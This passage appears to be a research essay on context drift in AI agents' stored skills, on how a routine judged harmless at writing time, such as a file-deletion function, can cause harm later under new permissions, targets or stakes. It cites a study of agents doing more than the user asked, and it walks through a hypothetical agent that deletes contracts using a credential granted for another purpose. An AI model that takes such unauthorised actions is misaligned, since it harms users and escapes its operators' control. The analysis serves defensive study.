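# Context drift between when an agent writes a code skill and when it runs

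## Stored skills, stored notes and the gap between check and use

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads the state of its surroundings, chooses an action such as clicking on a web page or running a shell command, reads the result and chooses again. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and ordinary use does not change them. An agent therefore loses whatever it worked out during a task when the task ends, unless something outside the weights keeps it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still starts from nothing on the next one.

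Developers deal with this by giving the agent a store. The agent finishes a task, extracts a routine or a lesson from the record of what it did, saves it under a description, and retrieves it when a later task resembles that description. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, split the loop into three operations: formation, which picks out what may be useful later and drops the rest of the record; evolution, which merges new entries with old ones and discards the stale; and retrieval. Slightly simplified, their formula for the agent's action at step t is

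a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q)

where π is the policy (in practice the language model), o_t is what the agent currently observes, m_t is whatever the store supplied, and Q is the task. Stored experience changes behaviour by way of m_t, with the weights left alone.

### Programs in a library, workflows in a prompt

Two early systems show the main ways of filling such a store. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes code for it, and receives the game's feedback and any error messages. A second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic, using the agent's state and the task to judge whether the program succeeded. If the program still fails after four rounds of rewriting, the system moves on to another task. The system stores each program that passes in a library, indexed by an embedding (a list of numbers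 that represents the meaning of a text) of a short description of the program. For a new task, it embeds a rough plan together with the latest feedback from the game and fetches the five closest programs, which GPT-4 can then use to build a new one.

The library helped the agent in places it had never been. Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put the agent in a new world and gave it unfamiliar tasks. On average, it needed 18 rounds of prompting to craft a golden sword with the library and 30 without it. For a compass, it needed 18 with the library and 26 without.

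Voyager's critic checked whether the task had succeeded but did not check for harm. A harm check was hardly necessary in Minecraft, which Wang, Xie and colleagues call a safe and harmless environment. They add that humans would have to put safety constraints in place on physical robots. So Voyager's programs were harmless largely because they ran in Minecraft.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, built a web-browsing agent that stores workflows as text. In the version that learns as it goes, an evaluator model labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the system extracts workflows from the successes. Each workflow describes a goal and lists steps, with the page state, reasoning and action for each step. The extraction prompt asks for small sub-tasks with placeholders for specific values, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The system adds the workflows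 to the model's prompt, but the model still chooses every click. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, the agent completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous system.

The actions in these workflows look like code (CLICK, followed by a button's identifier), but the notation does not seem to matter much. When Wang, Mao and colleagues had a model reword the actions as plain sentences, results on a second benchmark, Mind2Web, changed little. The share of correct steps rose from 45.1% to 45.4%, and the success rate on whole tasks fell from 4.8% to 3.6%.

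Another variant turned each workflow into a function that the agent could call, so one call to "login" triggered five clicks and keystrokes in a fixed order. Agents used these functions in only 18.5% of tasks. The fixed order was a weakness when booking a flight, because typing "New York" into a booking site often brings up a list of nearby airports. A model following a workflow in its prompt can read that list, but the function runs its fixed sequence and picks an airport without checking the options on the screen.

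The flight case separates the two kinds of store better than file type does. A *skill* is a saved procedure that an agent can retrieve and use on a later task. A *code skill* is a skill saved as an executable program that the agent calls. A *note* is a memory or procedure in natural language, which the model reads and turns into actions each time it is used. The *carrier* is the form in which experience is stored, either code or notes. Voyager's programs are code skills. Agent Workflow Memory in its default version stores notes, even though they contain code-like actions, because the model reads them and then decides how to act. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes three systems that store different kinds of notes. Memp keeps stepwise procedures and revises them as evidence comes in, ReasoningBank keeps the reasoning from earlier episodes, and Mem0 keeps facts and preferences.

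Researchers use "skill" more loosely than this. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and found the word attached to six different things, among them programs, written lessons, small add-ons to a model's weights, and bare labels for what an agent can do. Jiang and colleagues try to give all of these a common form. For them a skill is a tuple

S = (C, π, T, R)

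in which C is an applicability condition, π the policy that does the work, T the condition for stopping, and R the interface (name, parameters, return values) through which an agent calls the skill. C takes the agent's current observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill suits them and 0 if it does not. Any difference between the place where a skill came from and the place where it is about to run would have to register in C, if it registers anywhere in the skill. In Voyager the nearest thing to C is the similarity between two descriptions.

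### The skill folder

The Agent Skills format stores code skills and notes together. Anthropic introduced it for its Claude models in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard in December of that year. A growing number of other products have since adopted it, according to the Agent Skills site, which documents the standard.

A skill in this format is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup the agent loads only the names and descriptions, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to match and uses the other files as needed. The instructions are a note and the scripts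 are code skills, so one folder can store the same experience in both forms.

One optional field states requirements such as software packages or network access, and another, which is experimental, lists tools approved in advance for the skill to use. No field records the data, permissions or stakes for which the author thought the skill acceptable. An author could put this in the description or the free-form metadata, but the standard does not ask for it.

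People write many of these skill folders, and Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* observes that most authors are subject experts who cannot tell whether a skill still works with a new model. Agents write them too. Anthropic advises users to have Claude save its successful approaches and common mistakes as text and code inside a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Google's *Developer’s Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills* (Nigam and Saboo, 2026) describes a "skill factory" pattern in which a running agent writes, loads and uses a new skill.

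Skills that agents write for themselves have so far done poorly even on usefulness. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while self-generated ones lowered them by 1.3. Li points out that a skill library also goes stale as tasks, tools, underlying models and safety constraints drift.

### The classic file race

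Security engineers know a fault with a similar structure. A *time-of-check to time-of-use gap* is the interval between a program checking a condition and something acting on the result, during which the condition can change. The textbook case comes from Unix, where some programs run with the privileges of their owner instead of those of the person who starts them. If the owner is the system administrator, such a program can write to any file on the machine. Suppose one of these programs writes to a file that the user names.

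1. The program asks the operating system whether this user, on their own authority, may write to the file. The file belongs to the user, so the answer is yes.
2. Before the program does anything else, the user removes the file and puts a symbolic link in its place, under the same name. A symbolic link is a pointer to another file, and this one points to the system's password file.
3. The program opens the file by name. The operating system follows the link, and the program overwrites the password file with the administrator's privileges.

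The check was correct for the file that was there at the time. But the program kept only the file's name between the check and the write, and by the time it wrote, that name pointed to a different file. The gap can be tiny, but attackers have found ways to lengthen it, for instance by making the victim program wait while the system reads directories from a slow disk.

This fault can occur without an attacker. In October 2025, a race condition of this kind in Amazon Web Services' system for managing internet addresses caused a large outage. The system applied outdated plans after it had cleaned up newer ones, and deleted the addresses of a database service that many other services relied on.

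### Forty disposable files

A small example shows how the same gap opens in an agent's store. An agent is working in a test workspace on a task that ends with a report. The workspace holds 40 disposable files, old exports among them that clutter the folder, and the agent writes a function to clear them out:

```python
def remove_old_exports(folder, days):
    cutoff = time.time() - days * 86400
    for path in Path(folder).iterdir():
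        if path.is_file() and path.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
            path.unlink()
```

The function deletes every file in the folder that was last changed more than the given number of days ago. It works, the report runs, and the agent saves the function as a code skill. A second agent in the same position saves a note instead: "Old exports pile up; delete those over 30 days old before running the report."

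Both are harmless there, mostly because of the surroundings. The *write context* of a stored item is the set of permissions, targets, stakes and purpose in force when the agent wrote and judged it. In this case the agent may delete files only inside one test workspace, the targets are the 40 files, a mistake does no harm because nobody needs any of them, and the purpose is to get a report out. The *run context* is the same four things when an agent uses the item, perhaps months later and in another department. *Context drift* is any difference between the two that changes whether the item is harmless.

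Neither the function nor the note records much of the context in which it was written. The function takes the folder and the age as arguments, so it will accept any folder the agent can reach. Its name mentions exports, but the code tests only age. The note fixes the age at 30 days and mentions the report, but leaves out the folder. These omissions are largely by design. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write generic, reusable functions, and Agent Workflow Memory removes specific details because a routine tied to one brand of cat food can't be reused to order something else, but this also removes the details that made the routine safe.

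The agent's judgment that the deletion is acceptable corresponds to the check in the file race, and each later call corresponds to the write. The parallel is close but not exact. The gap may last microseconds in the Unix case and months in the agent's. In the file race, someone swaps the object behind the name, whereas a stored function can stay unchanged while its surroundings change, and an agent with wider permissions could run it on a live archive without any malice. The Unix check is also an explicit query to the operating system, while an agent that writes a cleanup function for disposable files may never have considered whether the function is safe.

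The question is whether the judgment behind the function or the note still protects anyone when an agent uses it somewhere else. This bears on how far a model's trained values govern what it does through the things it has stored. Developers train models to weigh harm before they act, but that training works through the weights, so it can affect an action only where the model computes something that bears on the action. In the formula of Hu and colleagues, a note enters as part of m_t, and the model must produce the delete command itself, with the present task in its prompt. It may still carelessly wipe the whole folder with one command, but it has a chance to consider the deletion first. A call to remove_old_exports is also a single action of the model, but the loop in the code carries out the deletions that follow, whether there are 40 or 40,000. The agent must have exercised any caution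 when it wrote the function or must exercise it when deciding to call it, and a name and a one-line description give it little information about the risk at that later point.

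## What a judgment made at writing time covers

An agent that saves `remove_old_exports` after a clean run in the test workspace has learned something about how the function behaves there. Whether the function is harmless depends on where it runs as well as on its code, so one careful check can't settle the matter for every later use.

### Harm as a relation

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) give the example of deleting an email. The same command may or may not be appropriate, depending on what the email contains, whether the goal is to clear out trash or erase sensitive messages, and whether the account is for work or private use. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) similarly treats deleting a file as safe when the user has named it, and as risky when nobody has authorised the deletion or the file is critical.

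Harm is therefore a property of a pair:

H(s, c), with c = (permissions, targets, stakes, purpose)

H(s, c) is true if running routine s in context c does harm, and false otherwise. This is a simplification, since harm comes in degrees, but the decision whether to run a routine is also yes or no. The write context is c0 and the run context is c1. An agent that examines the routine in the test workspace and judges it correctly establishes that H(s, c0) is false, but establishes nothing about H(s, c) for any other context.

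Some researchers build this restriction into their definitions. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) sorts what a skill can do into eight capabilities, such as reading files or opening network connections, and lists ten forbidden combinations. A skill counts as "individually safe" if its capabilities alone match none of the ten. The paper warns that such a skill may still be unsafe under another policy.

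A stored judgment can fail because it was wrong or too narrow from the start, or because it was right and the context later changed. Only the second is context drift. Both happen with approvals in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security advisories in which a product did something lasting that a user or operator's approval didn't cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a configuration entry. Vendors classed four of those five, and none of the 12, as time-of-check to time-of-use faults. The sample is small and the selection rules were strict, so the proportions mean little.

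### When the judgment carries over

To get from "H(s, c0) is false" to "H(s, c1) is false" takes a further premise, and two different premises will do.

A judgment that a skill is harmless still holds if the harmlessness does not depend on what changed. Suppose an agent calls remove_old_exports on another test workspace, with 4,000 disposable exports instead of 40, to free disk space instead of preparing a report. The original deletion was harmless because nobody needed the files, and nobody needs these either, so the judgment carries over. Now suppose the agent calls it on a live archive that holds the only copies of some signed contracts. The contracts are old, so the function deletes them. This change affects the fact that made the function harmless, so H(s, c1) is true although the code is identical.

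The other premise is that the routine tests the conditions it relies on. Let G be such a test, and let the guarded routine run s if G(c) holds and stop if it does not. If G(c) guarantees that H(s, c) is false, and if stopping does no harm, then the guarded routine is harmless in every context. For the deletion function, a guard might look like this:

```python
SCRATCH = Path("/work/test-17")

def remove_old_exports(folder, days):
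    folder = Path(folder).resolve()
    if not folder.is_relative_to(SCRATCH):
        raise ValueError("written for the test workspace only")
    # the rest as before
```

An agent that calls this version on the archive gets an error message, and the contracts aren't deleted. But both conditions can fail. Stopping causes harm if the disk then fills up and takes down another service. The guard also checks where the files are as a proxy for whether anybody needs them. If a colleague starts keeping the only copy of a dataset in the test workspace, the guard lets the call through and the function deletes the dataset. In the write context the proxy was perfectly accurate, so the agent had no reason to look for a better one.

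Jiang and colleagues' definition of a skill includes an applicability condition, C, which is a natural place for such a guard. C depends on purpose through the agent's goal, but it depends on permissions, targets and stakes only if the agent observes them. The agent usually doesn't observe how much a file matters to somebody in another department.

### Early and late binding

Binding is the step that gives a name or placeholder its concrete value. Some parts of a routine get theirs when the agent writes it (early binding), and others when the routine runs (late binding). Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of agents that operate web browsers, write Bind(a, s) for the element or value that an action a refers to when the page is in state s. The fault they look for occurs when

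Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

where s_c is the state of the page at the check and s_u its state at the use. The agent issues the same action, and the action lands on something else.

The deletion function has parts of both kinds.

| Part | Binding | How it can cause drift |
|---|---|---|
| The rule "delete whatever is older than the cutoff" | Early | The rule suits exports, and the folder now holds contracts |
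| A hard-coded path, such as /work/test-17 | Early | The path stays the same while people put other files there |
| The arguments folder and days | Late | The caller passes a folder that the writer never saw |
| The current folder | Late | "exports" means whichever exports folder lies below the place where the program starts |
| Credentials | Late | The system blocks a deletion under a test account and allows it under an administrator's |
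| The clock and the files' dates | Late | A restored archive keeps its original dates, so all of it counts as old |

With late binding, every call takes part of its context from outside the function. Credentials are the clearest case because they appear nowhere in the function. *TRUSS* (2026) states the rule that a skill's effective authority follows the permissions its host agent exposes. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a skill in the Agent Skills format runs with all the user's privileges unless the surrounding software adds prompts or lists of allowed tools.

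Early binding causes drift in the opposite way, because the value stays fixed while its environment changes. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied skills that were correct when written but failed later because a package, web address or configuration had changed. They found that a value's role matters more than the value itself. A version number in a comment can go out of date without consequence, but the skill depends on that same number when it appears in an installation command. Automated probes that ignored this difference raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed. Fan and colleagues' method, which first sorts values by role, raised none in 599 such cases.

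The benchmark covers eight kinds of technical change, from moved addresses to new login mechanisms. These changes tend to break a skill, and a broken skill usually produces an error. But when people have begun to use a folder for something important, the deletion function still works there as written and produces no error.

Binding a reference early ensures that a later action reaches the same object, but not that the object still means the same thing. Early binding is a standard remedy for the classic fault, where a program opens a file once and keeps it open instead of looking up the name again. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites whose pages changed between the agent's decision and its click. Agents that clicked on screen coordinates hit the wrong thing when an advertisement pushed the page down. Agents that referred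 to elements by their identifiers often coped with this, but they still failed when the element stayed and its content changed, for instance when the price of a ticket rose from $500 to $700 after an agent with a limit of $600 had decided to buy. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change.

### A stored result and a stored input

When an agent saves a code skill s, it has considered s in context c0 and found nothing wrong, so the skill's presence in the library amounts to a verdict of "harmless". The library is like a cache, a table where a program keeps computed answers for reuse. A cache works if it stores each answer under every input the answer depends on. A skill library stores the verdict under s but not the context c, so it returns the verdict for c0 in every context.

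A note informs a judgment the agent makes later. If the agent reads its note about old exports while working in the live archive, the model writes a new routine, s1, to run there, based on the note and what it knows of c1. The question is then whether H(s1, c1) is true, and the model may decide to list the files first, or to delete only those with "export" in their names.

A stored input lets the model make a later judgment but does not ensure that it will make one, or that the judgment will be good. Much depends on what else is in the prompt. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes an experiment on agents that do more than the user asked. When the experimenters removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate of such extra actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from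 0.0% to 17.1%. If agents rely that much on an explicit statement of scope, a note that leaves out its scope is a poor input. A note that contains a verdict, such as "these files are safe to delete", also stores a result, although the model can still disagree with it.

### Where the file race stops being a guide

In the Unix race, only the file behind the name changes, and programmers can remove the gap between checking permission and opening the file. The program can temporarily take on the user's identity and open the file without a separate permission check. The operating system then checks permission as part of opening the file. Programmers call this combined operation atomic because nothing can come between its parts.

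*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a tamper-proof record that ties an approval to a particular actor, action, resource and set of parameters for a limited time. The record also includes a version number for the state of authority under which it was issued. If any of these no longer match when the agent acts, the system rejects the approval. A similar record can cover the parts of a skill's context that have values a computer can compare, such as an account, a path or a parameter.

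"Harmless" has no such value. Even if the system locked the 40 old exports against changes and fixed the agent's permissions and the function's arguments, the exports could become evidence in a customer's lawsuit. Deleting them would then do serious harm, although nothing on the disk had changed. The harm depends on what people need and expect, and no operation can freeze that for as long as a skill stays in a library. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem with permissions, called authorization decay. Once-valid authority becomes stale or excessive because the task is finished, the user has changed the instructions or an object has become more sensitive. Expiry dates help only partly, since an access token can outlast the task it was meant for.

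None of this requires an attacker. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often ordinary change overturns a verdict in five simulated self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace that repairs its own faults. The same fixed checker was applied twice to each action taken from recorded runs, first in the state where the system had proposed it and then in the state eight simulation steps later. In the notation above, s stayed constant and c changed. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in the most stable system and 48.4% in the least stable. These figures include actions that went from unacceptable to acceptable. Of the actions that were acceptable at first, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become unacceptable, depending on the system.

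Age alone did not explain the changes. In the marketplace, the rate roughly doubled from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, while in the sensor network it was already near 48% after one step and then hardly moved. So a skill can be out of date soon after it is written. The percentages don't transfer to code skills, because the simulators define an acceptable action by a threshold on a single number, such as packet loss of no more than 10%. Shraga and colleagues estimate how long an approval will last from the distance to that threshold, but deleting a folder has no comparable number.

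### Races within a single task

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study to look for the classic time-of-check to time-of-use fault in language-model agents. It locates the fault between two successive actions of an agent, when an attacker or another process can change what the agent has just read or validated.

The benchmark TOCTOU-Bench builds on 97 existing tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. It excludes tasks designed for a different kind of attack and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since a check and a use need at least one call each. Of the remaining 66 tasks, 56 were labelled by hand as potentially vulnerable, meaning that an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed.

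They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 out of 66.
- State integrity monitoring has GPT-4o label in advance which pairs of tools could form a risky sequence, and halts the agent when such a sequence comes up. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the plans that the agent made itself.
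- Tool fusing merges a risky pair of tools into one. In the Slack environment the average pause between the two calls shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the pause became 95% shorter. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable runs fell from about eight to about five, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Lilienthal and Hong also do not explain why only 12% of executed runs contained a vulnerability when the planner had produced vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks.

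The result on tool fusing is the most solid, but it also points to a weakness in stored code. The 1.7-second pause between two calls is mostly the time the model takes to read the first result and decide what to do next. Fusing the tools removes the pause by removing that step. This protects against a change between the calls, but the model loses the chance to notice something odd in the first result. A fused tool is in effect a small code skill, with the same weakness as the flight-booking function in Agent Workflow Memory, which chose an airport without reading the list.

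The study covers only changes within one task, not a routine that an agent writes in March and calls in September, so the fall from 12% to 8% does not show how often stored skills go out of date or how well anything prevents it. Later work has mostly kept to short gaps too. Rashidi's 2026 review found only two papers on time-of-check to time-of-use faults among its 39, *Mind the Gap* and the browser study by Jiang, Liu and colleagues. The gap in the browser study is the few seconds an agent takes to plan a click. Rashidi does identify a pattern across the field of systems checking an authorisation once and then trusting it forever, and cites the approval of an installed skill as an example. The usual method of testing may be one reason nobody has measured the longer gap. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that benchmarks which reset the context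 between tasks cannot detect patterns that extend across tasks, and a skill going stale in a library is such a pattern.

### Only a missing precondition?

A software engineer might reply that this is a familiar problem, an unstated *precondition*, which is a condition that must hold when a routine starts for its result to be acceptable. In that view, the deletion function should run only on disposable files, its author forgot to say so, and the fix is to write it down.

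The objection draws on a famous case, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The rocket was lost because its software included an unmodified component from Ariane 4, which failed under the new conditions. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a $500-million software error and blamed the component's unstated assumptions. They proposed contracts, which are explicit statements in the code of what a routine requires and what it delivers. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* disputes their diagnosis. The official inquiry had found that the developers deliberately left out a protection that their programming language offered. They had considered the danger and judged correctly for Ariane 4, since the value in question stayed within range on that rocket's flight path.

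The objection is logically correct. For any routine s there is a set of contexts in which H(s, c) is false, and every case of drift is an unblocked call from outside that set. But no program can test the precondition "run this only where it is harmless". A usable precondition has to name particular conditions, and the agent has to choose them while it knows only c0. Anything that holds throughout c0 is easy to overlook, such as the range of a value on Ariane 4 or the fact that the files in the test workspace are worthless.

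Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that people who write rules in advance cannot account for every context, so fixed rules forbid too much in some contexts and allow too much in others. Their small prototype showed both errors. An agent completed none of 20 office tasks under a fixed policy that barred all changes. It completed 12.2 on average under a policy that allowed everything except deletion, but that policy did not stop it from forwarding confidential emails when the task gave no reason to. The same forwarding was appropriate when the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails, so no fixed rule about forwarding would have been right in both cases.

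Agents can learn preconditions from experience. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a library that attaches a contract to each skill and revises the contract when a task's outcome contradicts it. This is a sensible way to find out where a skill applies if the worst it can do is fail to work. But if a skill deletes files, the agent may discover a missing condition only after losing files that the condition should have protected. Some conditions also can't be reliably checked even once someone has thought of them. Fan and colleagues note that their method can miss assumptions that have no reliable automatic test, and one such assumption is that nobody still needs a file.

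The objection is stronger for some routines than for others. A function that converts dates between formats has few preconditions, and an agent could list and test them all when it writes the function. For a deletion routine, the missing condition often concerns something that did not exist when the agent wrote the code, such as an account with wider permissions, a folder created later or a use that nobody had thought of.

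## How permissions, targets and stakes change while the code stays the same

The context of remove_old_exports can change in several ways without anyone editing the code. Only some of these changes leave a trace that the agent can see around the time of the call.

### One change at a time

Start with permissions. The agent wrote the function under a test account. Suppose that it once got the path wrong and made this call, which points at the company's production store:

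```python
remove_old_exports("/mnt/shared/exports", 30)
```

The test account can read that store but can't delete anything in it. The function lists the files, tries to delete the first one more than 30 days old, and stops with a permission error. No files are lost, and the agent corrects the path and carries on.

Later, an administrator gives the agent a credential for the production store so that it can file its finished reports there. The agent makes the same mistake with the same two arguments, and this time the function deletes every file past the cutoff. The permission error had been an accidental safeguard, and the new credential removed it. The function also deletes any files past the cutoff that colleagues have marked read-only, because on a Unix file system the right to delete a file normally comes from the folder that holds it.

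The agent learns little from the result, because the function returns None whether it deleted 40 files, 4,000 or none.

The targets can also change while the account stays the same. If the folder argument points to 300 signed contracts, all more than a month old, and 12 drafts that somebody edited this week, then with the age set to 30 days, the function deletes the contracts and leaves the drafts. A signed contract doesn't change, so its file keeps an old date, while a draft gets a new date whenever someone works on it. Age was a fair sign that an export had become useless, but it is closer to a sign that a contract is final, so the function deletes the files that matter most.

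This change is detectable because the path and file names are different. But the function never prints the names, and the agent sees them only if it lists the folder before the call.

Purpose, the fourth part of the context, tends to change what the code does by changing the arguments the agent passes. Unlike the agent that was preparing a report, an agent that wants to free disk space has a reason to choose the fullest folder it can find and a low number of days.

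Changes in stakes are harder to see than changes in permissions or targets. Suppose the agent deletes an old export that a colleague turns out to need. The storage system copies everything each night, so the colleague gets the file back in ten minutes. Then the storage team switches off the nightly copies to save money. The agent makes the same call under the same account, on the same folder containing the same files. The function makes the same deletions and returns the same None, but now nobody can undo the mistake. The backup setting belongs to another system, which the function never queries and the agent has no particular reason to query.

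### Two changes, each tolerable alone

Suppose the agent's account may delete files in both folders. The result then depends on what the files are and whether copies exist.

| | Backups on | Backups off |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable exports | Nobody misses the files | Nobody misses the files |
| Signed contracts | Someone restores them | The company loses them for good |

Someone who starts from the top left and tries each change separately will see, at worst, an afternoon spent restoring files. The loss occurs only when both changes are in place.

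Permissions add a third condition, because under the old test account even the call in the bottom right would have failed. In the notation H(s, c), and counting only lasting losses as harm,

H(s, c) = P(c) ∧ N(c) ∧ B(c)

where P(c) means that the account can delete the files, N(c) that somebody needs them, B(c) that no other copy exists, and ∧ stands for "and". Three yes-or-no conditions give eight contexts, and the function does lasting harm in just one of them. From the test workspace, where all three are false, an agent could test every single change and every pair of changes and get a clean result each time. With ten such conditions there would be 1,024 combinations to test.

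In a company, different people tend to make these changes. An administrator issues the credential, the legal department moves its contracts to the shared store, and the storage team turns off the backups. Each could check their own change carefully and correctly judge it tolerable without knowing that the skill exists.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

A program has *ambient authority* when it can use any permission its process holds without having to specify which one. Most ordinary code works this way. When the deletion function runs `path.unlink()`, it gives the operating system only a file name. The operating system allows or refuses the deletion based on the account's permissions, even though the function's author may have intended it for a single test workspace.

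In the classic account of what can go wrong, *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to put debugging output. The staff also had the compiler record statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored these in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in SYSX.

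The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concludes that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written, and that "it became wrong when we added home files license". The license changed the code's permissions, and it was added for the statistics, which had nothing to do with debugging output.

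He also finds fault with each check a programmer might add. Stopping the compiler from writing to other directories would block users who had good reasons to send output there. Blocking only SYSX would have required the programmer to know a name that did not exist when the code was written, and some users might have legitimate access to that directory. Blocking the billing file by name would not protect the other sensitive files in SYSX, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added.

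Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acts with authority from two sources, the user who starts it and the licence. It should write statistics under the licence and debugging output under the user's authority, but it cannot indicate to the operating system which authority it is using. His remedy was to limit what the program can reach by giving it a token that identifies one file and authorises writing to it.

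The agent with the production credential is in much the same position. The administrator issued the credential so that the agent could file reports, and the agent used it to delete files. Unlike the compiler, which had its own licence, a saved function has none and runs with whatever authority the agent holds, in line with the rule in *TRUSS*. So the confused deputy is the agent as a whole, which carries out one person's request with permissions that another person granted for something else.

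Hardy adds that tracing the fault to the licence would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A skill library makes this job larger. One new credential changes the run context of every skill the agent can call, so to know whether it was safe to issue, an administrator would have to check every stored function that writes or deletes anything. Adding exceptions to the rules doesn't help much. Tymshare tried that, and each new clause that let programs open more files created security problems in programs that had been secure before. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

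### Ariane 5 and a flight path that nobody tested

There seems to be no well-documented public case yet of an agent doing damage by running a saved script in the wrong environment. Ordinary software has a longer record, and the loss of the first Ariane 5 is among its best-documented failures. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's two inertial reference units, which measure its orientation and movement, ran the same software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

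One part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although its results were meaningless after liftoff. On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping it running had allowed the launch team to resume a briefly interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the team kept it for commonality. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

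The alignment code computed a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The developers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal value, because the computer had a workload limit of 80% and they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were therefore assuming that the rocket would not pick up much horizontal speed while the alignment code was running.

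Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4 and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the conversion overflowed in the backup unit, and about a twentieth of a second later it overflowed in the active one. Both units shut down, as their specification required. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up. The backup unit gave no protection because it ran the same code on the same flight.

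The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. Ariane 4's flight path had kept those variables within safe limits without any check in the code, much as the permission error kept the deletion function out of the production store.

The Board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure. In such a test, engineers feed the unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable reproduces the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran one with the Ariane 5 flight path, mainly because the project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. Later simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the real units, partly because the team considered the units already fully qualified. The Board saw a definite risk in treating equipment as validated by its own tests or by its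 earlier use on Ariane 4.

The Ariane 501 inquiry board recommended that reviewers identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software. The European Space Agency announced that the programme would act on all the board's recommendations. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) describes measures that include running real trajectories on the inertial reference unit's electronics and sharing more information in both directions, so that the people responsible for a piece of equipment learn how the rocket will use it.

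Tests of agent skills have the same problem. *TRUSS* runs each candidate skill in a disposable workspace with synthetic data, no network access for commands and no access to the host machine's resources. This is a sensible way to test a skill that might be dangerous, but a deletion in that workspace does no harm. The paper acknowledges that its results still depend on which scenarios the tests cover.

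### Knight Capital and the reused flag

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a retired routine started running again, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. An old routine in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop once enough shares had traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The move disabled the counter for Power Peg, so the routine could no longer stop. This did no harm for seven years because no order activated Power Peg.

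In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It intended the code to replace the old Power Peg routine on all eight of the router's servers, and the code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server. When the flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares had already traded. The router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

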